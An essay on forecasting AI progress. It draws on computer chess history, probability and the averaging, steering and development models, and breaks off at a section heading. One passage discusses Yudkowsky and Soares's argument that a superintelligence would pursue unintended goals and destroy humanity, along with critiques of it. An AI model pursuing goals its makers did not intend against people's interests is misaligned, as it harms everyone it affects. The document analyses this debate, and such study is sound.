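# Whether progress in AI can be predictable in kind even when the particular systems built are not

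## Predicting a kind of AI and predicting a particular system

A forecast about AI can concern an ability, for example that some machine will one day play chess, write software or prove theorems as well as the best people. It can also concern a particular machine, including how its makers will build it, what it will do well and where it will go wrong. Some forecasters are confident about the ability and admit to knowing almost nothing about the machine. Computer chess helps show why this need not be evasive, because people spent forty years forecasting the machine that would beat the world champion and recorded what they expected.

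They faced four separate questions: whether such a machine would be built, when, what method it would use to play, and what its play would be like in detail.

### The machine that beat the world champion

By 1990 most people who built chess machines agreed that a computer would one day beat the world champion. "Eventually, the world champion will lose to a computer," Feng-hsiung Hsu, who later designed the winning machine's chips, told the Los Angeles Times in 1989. *ComputerChess History* includes both Ken Thompson's (1990) view that the goal was in sight and its editors' statement that "inevitably the humans must concede". This agreement was recent and never complete. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* reports that a panel of experts at a 1984 conference could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human. *Computer chess* (van den Herik, 2018) recounts that in 1986 the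 psychologist Adriaan de Groot argued that a computer could never beat the champion, because grandmasters depend on intuition and nobody can program it.

The date was harder to predict, but forecasters could use ratings to measure progress. Chess players have an Elo rating, which rises when they score better than expected given their opponents' ratings. According to Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should take about 76% of the points. Programs were rated too. In 1986 David Levy, a chess master who had long bet against the machines, extrapolated from program ratings between 1967 and 1985 and predicted that a machine would reach world-champion level in 1994. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997, so Levy's forecast, made eleven years before the match, was three years early.

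The median expert forecast was about as accurate as Levy's line, but some individual forecasts were much worse. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps, Whitley and others, 1993), the online discussion that Levy's line comes from, also includes forecasts made in 1989 by 43 computer scientists and strong players. Their median was about 2000, and their mean was 2005, excluding those who answered "never". Levy himself answered 2014, which suggests that he did not much trust his graph. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the former computer champion Cray Blitz, had answered 2000 but moved to 2010–2020 by 1993, because programs could not judge when a lone advanced pawn was a strength and when it was a burden. He was right about this weakness, but knowing the machines' faults better than almost anyone moved his forecast away from the true date.

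In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) explain why a trend line might work for chess. A chess program looks ahead through a branching tree of moves. Each extra half-move of depth (one player's turn) multiplied the positions to examine by about six and had added about 200 rating points. Their machine Deep Thought played at roughly 2600, and they planned a successor a thousand times faster. That speed would allow a little under four more half-moves, worth nearly 800 points, so they forecast a rating of 3400, which they said was 500 points above Kasparov's record. They thought the new machine might beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992".

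It did not, partly because the machine was late. Chabris reported in *The Last Human Champion?* (1996) that the plan called for 1,000 chess chips, too many for a team of three. The version of Deep Blue that first played Kasparov, in February 1996, had about 200 chips and examined about 100 million positions a second, a tenth of what the team had promised. But the rule also overestimated the machine's strength. At 100 million positions a second, it predicts a rating near 3150, well above Kasparov's, yet Deep Blue lost the match 4–2. Six games are a small sample, but the result is hard to reconcile with the rule.

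The date also depends on which event the forecasters meant. Deep Blue won a single game in 1996 and a match in 1997. Even after the match, Levy (1997) would only place it among the world's top four players. According to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a study by the research group AI Impacts, the best machine's rating passed the best human's in 2006. The earliest and latest of these dates are ten years apart, though people loosely call them one event.

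Early forecasters did badly at predicting the method. Claude Shannon, who laid the groundwork for chess programs around 1950, saw that a machine could either examine a few promising moves, as people do, or examine every move to a certain depth. He concluded that chess was too complex for the second approach, but Deep Blue won with a refined version of it. Hsu and colleagues write that in the early decades the researchers who wanted machines to play as humans do "had most of the say". In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a program would become chess champion within ten years. Someone who shared his confidence would probably have named the wrong kind of program.

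John McCarthy did foresee the winner's design, though. In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific* (1989), he expected known techniques and faster hardware to beat the champion within ten years, probably with special chess chips. All of that came true. The method became predictable once the machine was less than a decade away and most of its parts already existed.

The programs that came after Deep Blue were harder to predict. McCarthy also expected radically new ideas to take over the field one day, but could not say which. In 2017 AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, beat the leading conventional program, Stockfish, by 64 points to 36. Stockfish's developers later added a neural network (a large web of simple calculations whose strengths the computer adjusts from examples) to judge positions, and in version 16.1 they deleted the hand-written rules that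 had recorded what people knew about judging them. Much of the old design survived, and on the best hardware Stockfish still searches more than 500 million positions a second.

Chabris wrote that Deep Blue's builders could read every line of its program but could rarely predict its move in a given position. They could still expect it to play well, much as anyone can expect Kasparov to beat a beginner without knowing the moves. In the fifth game of the 1996 match, Kasparov offered a draw. The team declined in order to learn more about their machine, and Deep Blue then played a series of weak moves and lost. A year later, Kasparov suspected human help because one of its moves seemed too good for a computer and another seemed too bad.

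Go, a board game that computers took longer to master, followed much the same pattern. The editors of the 1990 chess book expected it to need programs built around knowledge more than search. Brundage (2016) notes in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs' strength in 2011 and predicted a superhuman program in four years, which was one year off. DeepMind's AlphaGo, the program that reached that level, combined neural networks with search in a new way. Brundage adds that progress had slowed in between, so the same exercise a year before AlphaGo would probably have given a later date. Chess and Go show that the four questions can have different answers. But both games have fixed rules and a rating scale, and both are famous because the machines won, so they are poor evidence of how often such forecasts succeed.

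### Kinds and particular systems

A *kind* of AI is a class of AI systems defined by what they can do, whatever their design. "Machines that can beat the world chess champion in a match" is a kind that includes Deep Blue, AlphaZero and today's Stockfish, though they work very differently. A *particular system* is one model or program, with its own design, training, abilities and faults. Forecasts of whether and when AI will be able to do something concern a kind, while forecasts of detailed properties concern particular systems. Forecasts of method fall between the two because many systems can share a method, but they require predicting something about design, which forecasts of a kind do not.

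Doing without it makes the forecast safer, and elementary probability shows by how much. Suppose that every way for claim A to come true is also a way for claim B to come true. "Deep Blue will beat Kasparov in 1997" stands in that relation to "some machine will beat the world champion by 2000". The probability of B is then the probability of A plus whatever chance B has of coming true without A:

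P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) ≥ P(A)

The added term cannot be negative, so the broader claim is never the less likely one.

Now take three lines of research, any of which might give machines a certain ability by a certain date, with chances of 30%, 20% and 10%. Each will more likely fail than succeed. If at most one of them can succeed, perhaps because the money will stretch to only one, the chances simply add up, and the ability arrives with probability 60%. If the three are independent, so that the fate of one has no bearing on the others, the ability fails to arrive only when all three fail:

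1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 1 − 0.504 = 0.496

That is just under 50%. The figure is lower because two or three routes succeed together in some futures, and each of those futures counts only once. So a forecaster who would bet against each route individually can reasonably give the ability a 60% chance in the first case and nearly even odds in the second.

Routes can share a weak point. If the two weaker routes work only in futures where the strongest also works, the chance that at least one works is just the strongest route's 30%. De Groot raised this kind of objection to computer chess. If intuition had been both indispensable and impossible to program, every design would have failed. A broad claim can also be unlikely even when several routes lead to it. If three routes have chances of 3%, 2% and 1%, the chance that at least one works is at most 6%.

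### What a broad claim has to exclude

Making a forecast vaguer makes it safer but less useful, and a forecast vague enough to be certain is worthless. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) count a statement about future AI as a prediction only if it could turn out false, so that people who believe it expect different things from people who don't. They also observe that clarifying a claim's hidden assumptions usually makes it more likely to be true but less powerful. One of their examples is a proof that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. The proof still allows for a program that outperforms every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so it excludes almost nothing of interest, even though it seems at first to rule out AI.

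A small bet on computer chess is a better model. In 1985 Steven Edwards, a contributor to the online discussion that reported Levy's graph, bet $50 that a program would reach a US rating of 2400 before the end of 1990, and he won with about a year to spare. He then went double or nothing on a program reaching world-champion status, either by rating or by beating the human champion in a match, by the end of 1995. The second bet left open who would build the machine and how it would work, but it was still a real forecast because it specified a measurable capability, a deadline, and a condition under which Edwards had to pay. If he had bet only that computers would surpass humans at chess some day, he could never have lost. He lost the second bet about sixteen months before Deep Blue's victory.

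Judging a forecaster takes many forecasts. The usual test is *calibration*, which means that about 70% of the events the forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. Calibration is necessary, but anyone can achieve it by predicting only near-certainties. Forecasts about a kind of AI therefore have to be both well calibrated and narrow enough that people would notice if they failed.

### From chess programs to today's AI

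Deep Thought used a small-scale version of the technique behind current AI. It evaluated positions using about 120 adjustable numbers, and its builders had a computer set many of them by fitting the program to 900 games between masters. A *model*, in today's sense, is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of such numbers, often billions or more. *Training* is the automatic process that sets these numbers, repeatedly adjusting them to improve results on examples or tasks. *Training compute* is the number of calculations this takes.

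A *language model* learns to predict the next piece of a text, and developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out instructions. A *reasoning model* is a language model given extra training to work through a problem step by step before it answers, and much of that training rewards correct answers. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and is the closest equivalent of a chess rating for these systems. A *paradigm* is the general method that most leading AI systems of a period share. Chess programs changed paradigms when they began to judge positions by learned methods instead of hand-written rules.

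Chess was one narrow ability, but forecasters now disagree about *powerful AI*, meaning AI that matches or beats skilled people at most intellectual work, including AI research. Can anyone have good reason to expect it within a stated range of years without knowing what method will produce it or how any particular system will behave?

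## How an outcome can be predicted when the steps cannot

A broad forecast is more likely to be right than a narrow one, but breadth alone is not a reason to think it likely. A forecaster also needs to explain why many different sequences of events would lead to the same outcome. Random steps may largely cancel out, so that almost every sequence ends the same way (*averaging*). Something may correct the course whenever it drifts from a target (*steering*). Or a process may follow an inherited plan that tolerates variation along the way, as an embryo's growth does (*development*). Each explanation requires different knowledge and can fail in different ways.

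### Averaging

The share of heads in many tosses of a fair coin is predictable even though each toss is not. In n independent tosses, the share varies around one half with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.5/√n. For 10,000 tosses that is 0.005, so the share will fall between 49% and 51% about 95 times in 100.

The forecaster has to know the chance of heads on each toss and that the tosses do not affect one another. If the coin lands heads 52% of the time, the forecast of 49% to 51% will fail about 98 times in 100, and more tosses will make it fail more often because the share will settle closer to 52%. If someone glues the coins together so that they all land the same way, the share will be 0% or 100%, however many coins there are.

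The same kind of counting predicts how heat behaves. *Perpetual Motion Beliefs*, an essay about people who hope to get round the laws of physics, uses the example of a glass of boiling-hot water. Nobody knows the exact state of its molecules, but almost all the possible states lead to a cooler glass. The exceptions are so improbable that the essay treats hoping for one as a mistake.

Some forecasts of this type sound bolder than they are. *disjunctions antipredictions etc* calls them "antipredictions", meaning claims that startle people but stay close to what we would predict if we knew nothing. It gives the example of an Australian who put his chance of winning a new lottery at fifty-fifty, because either he would win or he wouldn't. Predicting that he will lose contradicts his estimate, but requires only knowing how many tickets there are.

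### Steering

The outcome of a chess game between a champion and a weaker player is predictable for another reason. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher best known for his warnings about the technology, asks what a poor player can mean by calling Kasparov better than an ordinary grandmaster. The poor player would guess the same next move for both, whichever looked best. But the belief still has content, because the poor player expects that the game will probably end in a position where Kasparov has won. A vast number of positions fit that prediction, and a vast number of others would prove it wrong.

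Yudkowsky's other example is a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. Yudkowsky cannot predict a single turn, yet he is confident that they will arrive, and would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town. His confidence depends on knowing that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. He uses the term *optimisation process* for anything, including natural selection, that steers towards a target. Such forecasts are possible because the results of an optimisation process vary less than its steps.

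A thought experiment in a companion essay shows that the forecast of the result does not come from forecasts of the moves. Suppose that Yudkowsky writes down, for any chess position, the probability he would give to each of Kasparov's possible moves, and that a computer then plays by picking moves at random with those probabilities. He would forecast the computer's next move exactly as he would Kasparov's, but he would expect to beat the computer and lose to Kasparov. A surprising move by the computer is probably a blunder, while one by Kasparov probably means that Kasparov has seen something Yudkowsky missed, which makes Yudkowsky more confident of losing. His forecasts of the result can differ even though his forecasts of the moves are the same, because no human can work out what move-by-move probabilities imply for whole games. He also knows that Kasparov is trying to win and is good at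 it, which he could not work out from the probabilities.

Forecasts of this kind fail when the driver decides to go somewhere else, when a flood closes the only bridge to the airport, or when someone equally capable works toward the opposite outcome. For example, Kasparov's record against grandmasters did not settle whether he would beat Deep Blue.

### The pinball and the thermostat

Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that predicting an outcome without predicting the steps is not special to intelligence. One of them, addressed in a reply as Nominull, pointed out that no one can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, yet it still ends up in the hole, so the same reasoning would make gravity intelligent.

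Several people replied. One observed that if something blocks the hole, the ball comes to rest somewhere else. Another wrote that gravity never makes water climb a little now so that it can fall a long way later, whereas planners often accept such detours (a chess player may give up a queen to win). A third noted that anyone who knew the odds of each bounce could calculate where the ball would end up from those odds alone. The odds of each of Kasparov's moves would not be enough to predict the result of his game, as the randomised player shows.

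The sharpest reply concerned a related suggestion, that nature optimises because disorder always increases. The commenter answered that someone who is 99.9999% sure a system will end in a class containing 99.9999% of its possible states knows nothing. Steering can reach a very small class of outcomes, whereas averaging leads to large ones. Pinball fits this distinction slightly awkwardly, because the hole takes up little of the table. But the table's slope guides the ball towards the hole, and another commenter pointed out that an intelligent designer built the machine.

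A commenter called Richard made a different objection, that there is nothing strange about predicting an outcome without predicting the steps. If he sets a thermostat to 20°C, he can predict the room's temperature indefinitely, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and the number of people in the room. A control system responds to current circumstances, so its actions are as unpredictable as those circumstances, but its result is steady because it selects the actions that produce that result. Another reader answered that this was Yudkowsky's point. Richard disagreed, since Yudkowsky had contrasted such cases with ordinary prediction, which works forward from the present step by step. Richard said astronomers don't do that even for planets. They fit an orbit to their observations, add corrections for the pull of other bodies, and calculate a future position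 directly.

Richard's objection makes the essay's idea less mysterious but also more widely applicable. If a thermostat can make a room's temperature predictable, then a predictable outcome requires only a way to detect errors and enough power to correct them, not intelligence or a plan. Richard's own forecast also depends on that power, because on a cold enough night the room will cool even with the heater running continuously.

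### Development

Embryos reach the same body plan by routes that vary from case to case. Identical twins start with the same genes and end up with the same arrangement of organs and limbs, but their fingerprints differ because the ridges form under local conditions in the womb. A doctor can therefore predict ten fingers with great confidence but can say almost nothing about their prints. An embryo can also reach its body plan after being disrupted. In 1891, the biologist Hans Driesch shook sea-urchin embryos apart at the two-cell stage, and single cells grew into complete, though smaller, larvae.

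A doctor can predict what form an embryo will grow into without understanding how it develops. The doctor only needs to have seen many earlier members of the species and to know that this embryo is growing in normal conditions. Abnormal conditions can make the prediction wrong. Around 1960, for example, the drug thalidomide, which pregnant women took for nausea, caused thousands of babies to be born with shortened or missing limbs.

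The futurist John Smart applies the biological contrast to technology. He calls change "evolutionary" when it is experimental, varied and unpredictable, and "developmental" when it has a direction and would probably happen again if history started over. The arrival of computers, for example, might be developmental and the layout of their keyboards evolutionary. If Smart is right, forecasters should look for the developmental part and admit that they can't predict the rest. People do something close to this when they predict a kind of AI without describing the particular systems.

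A doctor can predict how a baby will develop from having seen other babies, but we have only one history of technology to observe. With only one history, it is easy to call whatever happened developmental afterward. The nearest substitute for a second history is independent invention, as when peoples who had no contact each took up farming. But Times Higher Education's *The industrial evolution* lists both convergence, where separate lines arrive at similar results, and path dependence, where early accidents fix what comes later, among its parallels between biology and the history of technology. A forecaster would need to know in advance which of these applies to the invention in question.

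Technology also lacks an obvious counterpart to the genome. An embryo's plan is reliable because natural selection has refined it over very many generations. Physical law and human wants may limit what people invent, but neither is a set of instructions for building it. Brey (2008) questions the usual view that artefacts, unlike organisms, owe their form to the foresight of designers, and asks whether evolutionary processes explain them better. If they do, any regularity in technology comes from selection among many attempts, and so resembles steering more than the growth of an embryo.

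### Disturbing the process

Richard remarked that an observer can detect a control system inside a sealed box by noticing that the result stays the same while the actions vary. This suggests a test in which an observer disturbs the start or the steps, then watches both the end and the later steps.

If someone sets the first 100 of 1,000 coins to heads by hand and tosses the rest, the expected number of heads rises from 500 to 550, because the other 900 coins do not produce extra tails to compensate. If a person instead lays the coins down one at a time, aiming for exactly 500 heads, and the first 100 are again set to heads, the total will still be 500 heads, because the person will lay the other 900 as 400 heads and 500 tails.

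Driesch's embryos also compensated for disturbances, so to tell development from steering we have to change what counts as success. If the flight leaves from another airport, the friend drives to that one, but a mouse embryo grows into a mouse even where another body would serve it better.

The disturbance has to be the right size to distinguish an average from a thermostat. Turning over one coin in 1,000 barely changes the total, so after a small disturbance an average can look as stable as a temperature held by a thermostat, while a strong enough shock will overwhelm any thermostat. Researchers also can't run this experiment on history at will, so they have to look for accidents that interrupted a process and see what happened next.

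### Easy calls and hard calls

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than all of humanity together, would kill everyone if anyone built it with methods like today's. They divide predictions into easy calls and hard calls. Adler explains in a review of the book that an easy call predicts the state a system will settle into whatever path it takes, while the answer to a hard call can change with small differences along the way. The book's hard calls include when superintelligence will arrive, whether it will need a new paradigm, and by what steps it would defeat humanity.

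*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a supplement on the book's website, argues that people can foresee a technology without knowing when it will arrive. The physicist Leo Szilard was the first to foresee the nuclear chain reaction, but when he wrote to warn the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have said that the first one would be ready to test in six years. Gwern similarly reports in *Timing Technology* that technology forecasts are often right about what is possible and desirable but much worse about when it will come. As with chess and Go, though, the best-known cases may be mostly successful predictions.

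The division is useful, but the easy calls are of different kinds. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes the book's opening examples, a lottery ticket that will lose and an ice cube that will melt in hot water, where "all that uncertainty adds up to a near-certain prediction". Both predictions rely on averaging. Quirk also searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and found, among others, that Stockfish will beat the reader at chess, that someone will eventually do whatever physics seems to allow, and that superhuman AI will cause human extinction. The Stockfish prediction relies on steering. The claim about physics assumes that people will want the thing and can find a way to it. The ice cube example supports neither claim, and Quirk objects that the comparison with physics hints at a confidence close to that of natural law. Easy calls can also fail, as in the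 book's example of Vesna Vulović, who survived a plane crash in 1972 that anyone would have expected to kill her.

The extinction claim is harder to classify. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, another of the book's supplements, explains that good predictors converge on the same answers because there is only one reality to predict, whereas equally skilled steerers can head for different destinations. Stockfish is known to steer towards checkmate, but nobody knows what a future superintelligence would steer towards, as Yudkowsky and Soares themselves insist. They argue, in Adler's summary, that it would have goals its makers did not intend and could achieve them best without people. This is a claim about where most of the goals it might acquire would lead, so it needs the kind of support that counting the tickets provides in a lottery. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett,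 Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) complains that the book does not supply the evidence its title leads readers to expect. Someone can accept that complaint and still think the arrival of powerful AI is an easy call, because its arrival and its consequences are separate forecasts.

### Which of these AI research resembles

Nobody directs AI research as a whole. Companies, universities and governments compete, and they want different things from it. But they compare their systems on many of the same benchmarks, and those who do well can expect customers, funding and staff. The stock market shows that such an arrangement can produce reliable results with nobody in charge. According to *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, market prices forecast companies' short-term fortunes far better than any individual could across so many companies, because anyone who spots a mistake can get rich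 by correcting it. Something similar may happen in AI. When a method stops improving, a laboratory that stays with it falls behind, and its rivals have good reason to try something else. This is steering in the sense that a thermostat steers, because errors lead to corrections even if no participant intends the overall result.

If that is the right comparison, a forecaster has to know what the field rewards. Benchmarks and customers reward ability at tasks, so forecasts of ability have better support than forecasts of honesty, safety or anything else that brings in less money and is harder to score. The rewards could change if investors lost interest or governments banned the work, and research would then go elsewhere or stop. Rewards can also fail to improve general ability, since a laboratory can raise its scores just by preparing for the test.

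Averaging also makes AI progress somewhat more predictable, because one failure matters less when many groups are trying many ideas. But the leading groups use similar methods, buy similar chips and depend on the same investors staying optimistic, so a single obstacle could stop most of them at once. The comparison with development is the weakest, because we have no earlier history of AI from which to learn the plan.

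The market comparison is imperfect because a trader can correct a share price in minutes with only information and money, whereas researchers whose method has stalled need a better one, which may take years to find or may not exist. The friend can drive to the airport because the city has an airport and a road to it. Human brains prove that the destination exists for AI, since they are physical systems that do the intellectual work that defines powerful AI, but they do not prove that a road leads there from present research. To predict that researchers will get there, a forecaster needs reason to believe that they will keep finding better methods when the current ones stall.

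## The argument from a process that improves its own design methods

Some forecasters expect AI researchers to keep finding better methods because each round of research improves the machines and helps researchers learn where to look next. If that knowledge accumulates, a forecaster can expect the search to succeed without knowing which methods it will produce.

This argument has no standard statement. The version below is a reconstruction from works by four authors, published between 1950 and 2019, none of whom puts it in quite this form. Here, the *development process* is the continuing cycle in which people, and lately AI systems too, propose AI designs and ways of finding designs, test them, and keep or drop them. A *design heuristic* is a rule of thumb about which designs or training methods are worth trying.

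1. Powerful AI is physically possible, and a search can find it.
2. AI researchers keep the designs that work and also keep design heuristics, so later searches have better aim.
3. Those heuristics go on improving far enough for the search to reach powerful AI.
4. Nothing stops the process before then.

Therefore the process will produce powerful AI, in a form the argument leaves open.

A toy example shows how the heuristics shorten a search. Suppose only one design in a million works and a researcher tries designs at random. She will need about a million tries on average. If she learns a rule that discards half the designs, all of them failures, she will need about half a million. Ten such rules, each halving what remains, bring the number below a thousand, though she still can't say which design she will end up with. But if one of her rules discards the half that contains the working design,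 she will never find it, however many good rules she adds.

The conclusion follows easily from the four premises, mostly because the argument relies so heavily on the words "far enough" in premise 3.

### Four sources and what they leave open

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) reached his version of the argument by estimating how long it would take to program a mind by hand. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* he wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than a billion binary digits of storage to pass for a human in a typed conversation. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people might finish in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He suggested instead writing a program like a child's mind and educating it. He didn't expect anyone to get a good child machine at the first attempt, so an experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned,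 and try another.

Turing compared the search for a good child machine with evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in the place of natural selection. He hoped it would be quicker, because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness "can probably think of the kind of mutation which will improve it". This is an early form of design heuristic, though Turing did not claim that experimenters would get steadily better at such diagnoses. He left most of the design open, including whether the child machine would be nearly blank or come with a complete system of logic. Its education might start with chess or with English, and he thought people should try both. He also expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil. He wrote that machines would "eventually" compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, but gave no date.

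In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) described machines taking over the experimenter's job. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good guessed that the first would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Today's leading systems are large neural networks, although their builders did not arrive at them through his theory of how brain cells group together. He declined to predict the principles of later machines, asking "who am I to guess". The loop starts only when a machine is already better than its designers. Good thought people would have to learn more about the brain or about thought to build such a machine, and his argument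 does not show that they will.

Most of the argument's structure comes from *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010). He begins with evolution, which produced human-level intelligence without any foresight. People have some foresight, so they should be able to produce it too, and much faster. To get from there to AI more intelligent than any person, he introduces the *extendible method*, a way of making AI that people can easily improve so that it produces more intelligent AI. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since doing it better does not make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain neuron by neuron may not be extendible either, because beyond some point a more accurate copy is no more intelligent. A program that learns is more promising, since its makers can improve the learning procedure or let it run longer.

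Chalmers adds the condition "absent defeaters" to each step. A *defeater* is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban. He does not count everything that would prevent superhuman AI as a defeater, since that would make the claim almost empty. If the method runs out of improvements, for example, that is not a defeater, and his argument has failed. He also allows "before long" to mean centuries. He writes that his arguments do not show how people will first achieve AI. He names brain copying, artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming as possible methods, and doubts only the last.

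Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) comes closest to the premise about heuristics. Clune observes that his fellow AI researchers keep replacing hand-designed parts with learned ones. In computer vision, they first wrote whole systems by hand. Then they wrote detectors for edges and textures and let a program learn how to combine them, and from about 2012 they let it learn everything. Clune expects the same to happen to the machinery of learning itself. An "AI-generating algorithm", as he calls it, would search automatically for better network designs, better learning procedures and better tasks to learn from. He admits that researchers had hardly begun to work on the search for better tasks.

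The alternative Clune describes is for people to invent each component and fit them together by hand. He lists dozens of known components and asks how many more there are, but still thinks this manual approach might succeed first. If his own approach does, he expects different runs to produce different kinds of intelligence, and he thinks people probably won't understand how the results work. He also leaves open how anyone could get evolution's results without its "unfathomable amounts of computation".

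### Whether a search can find it

The physical half of premise 1 is easier to defend. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that the brain depends on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. Chalmers answers that Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanism, so people could in principle build another device that uses the same processes. A claim about a kind of AI can cover that device even if it isn't a computer. To deny that powerful AI is possible at all, someone would have to hold that a nonphysical mind does some of the brain's work in a way that nothing artificial could match. Chalmers sees little evidence for that, though he doesn't regard the matter as settled.

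Evolution produced the human brain without being directed toward it, which seems to show that a search can find intelligence as well. But Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that we would see this however rarely it happens. If intelligence like ours evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the inhabitants of such a planet would still look back and see that evolution had produced them, just as they would if it happened on nearly every planet. Nobody would exist on the other planets to notice that it had failed there. So we can't tell from our own evolution whether evolution is a reasonable way to search for intelligence or whether we were extraordinarily lucky.

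How damaging this is depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if tails, a thousand. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if someone had picked you at random from all the people who exist (or all those of some relevant type). You were certain to be in the first ten rooms given heads and had a 1% chance given tails, so the probability of heads is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 99%. Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also evidence that many people exist. That makes tails a hundred times likelier before you look at your room number, and the two effects cancel, leaving even odds.

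Someone who accepts self-indication should be almost sure that intelligence evolves fairly easily, because there would then be far more planets with people like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that such a person should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it does, even if all the biological evidence made the opposite a trillion trillion times as probable. They recognise that many readers will object to drawing such a strong conclusion about biology from so little evidence. Someone who accepts only self-sampling learns nothing about this from the fact that we exist, and has to look at the details of evolution.

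Any intelligent species will find that its own ancestors became intelligent, but it need not find other clever animals, such as crows, so the useful evidence comes from them. Shulman and Bostrom note that our last common ancestor with the octopus, at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Birds are better studied. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, a review of brain research, puts the last common ancestor of birds and mammals at about 324 million years ago, and reports that crows and parrots, with brains of 1 to 25 grams, match the abilities of chimpanzees, with brains of around 400 grams. According to the *NSF Workshop Report* on intelligent behaviour in animals, the relevant part of the brain consists of dense clusters in birds and layers in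 mammals. If these animals really have comparable abilities, evolution produced those abilities at least twice, with different designs.

One reason for caution is that all these animals inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom allow that the neuron itself might have evolved by a rare accident. Another is that enlarging a crow's brain might never produce one like ours. Also, no other living species has reached human-level intelligence, although humans may have prevented that by driving their nearest competitors extinct.

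Barton and Barrett (2025) raise a deeper objection in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*. They argue that psychologists take their idea of intelligence from humans, look for it in other animals, and then conclude that it evolved repeatedly. In their view, an animal's thinking is inseparable from its senses and body, so the intelligence of a crow and that of an ape may not be two examples of the same thing. This matters less if we classify animals by what they can do, as we do with kinds of AI. A crow that picks out a tool it will need later has solved a problem, however its mind works. But solving a few such problems is far from doing most intellectual work, and Barton and Barrett give good reason not to treat the difference as only one of degree.

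The timing of evolution gives some further evidence. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, considers a planet on which life must pass through *n* steps, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than the planet's habitable lifetime *t*. On the rare planets where all the steps happen in time, they tend to be evenly spaced, and step *m* comes on average at

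m × t / (n + 1)

Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years into Earth's habitable lifetime of perhaps 5 or 6 billion years, which fits three to six hard steps. When Watson allows for the hundreds of millions of years that the planet took to change after some of these steps, the number falls to two or three. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were no hard steps and that complex life had to wait for a suitable environment, though they don't claim to have refuted the older model.

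The implications for AI depend on which steps were hard. Watson's leading candidates are photosynthesis that releases oxygen and the origin of complex cells, and engineers can skip both because computers run on electricity. But Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists of hard steps and found that all of them included the origin of humans, the step AI researchers have to match. Shulman and Bostrom's reading of the model allows at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, though even one would be a problem for AI researchers.

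AI now gives better evidence on this than animals do. Language models do things no crow has done, such as writing working software and proving theorems, and people found these models by trying designs. People would still have been here to see that search fail, so the observer-selection problem doesn't arise. This doesn't prove that the search will reach powerful AI, but it makes it hard to believe that the entire advance from crow to human intelligence took a kind of luck that engineers would also need.

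### What a blind search would cost

Shulman and Bostrom also estimated what it would take to rerun evolution on a computer. They counted the neurons of all living insects, multiplied by ten to allow for other animals, and arrived at about 10^25 neurons working for a billion years. Simulating all that in one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 calculations a second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. The fastest supercomputer of the time could perform 10^16. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years, so even the bottom of the range was a century away.

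Engineers could do better than evolution, which wastes a great deal of effort. It keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can't use the effect of one mutation to predict the effect of a similar one. Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much a more intelligent search would save. Their guesses range from 5 to 25 orders of magnitude, so the saving could be anything from a minor convenience to enough to make the project feasible.

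Premise 2 is that researchers make savings of this sort and keep them. There is little doubt that they keep them. The components Clune lists are designs that worked well enough for other people to reuse, and he also cites the AI researcher Richard Sutton's heuristic that simple methods able to use massive amounts of computing tend to win in the long run. But researchers can also keep bad heuristics, as the early chess programmers who wanted machines to play like people did. The field recovered because others were trying different approaches.

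### One route or several

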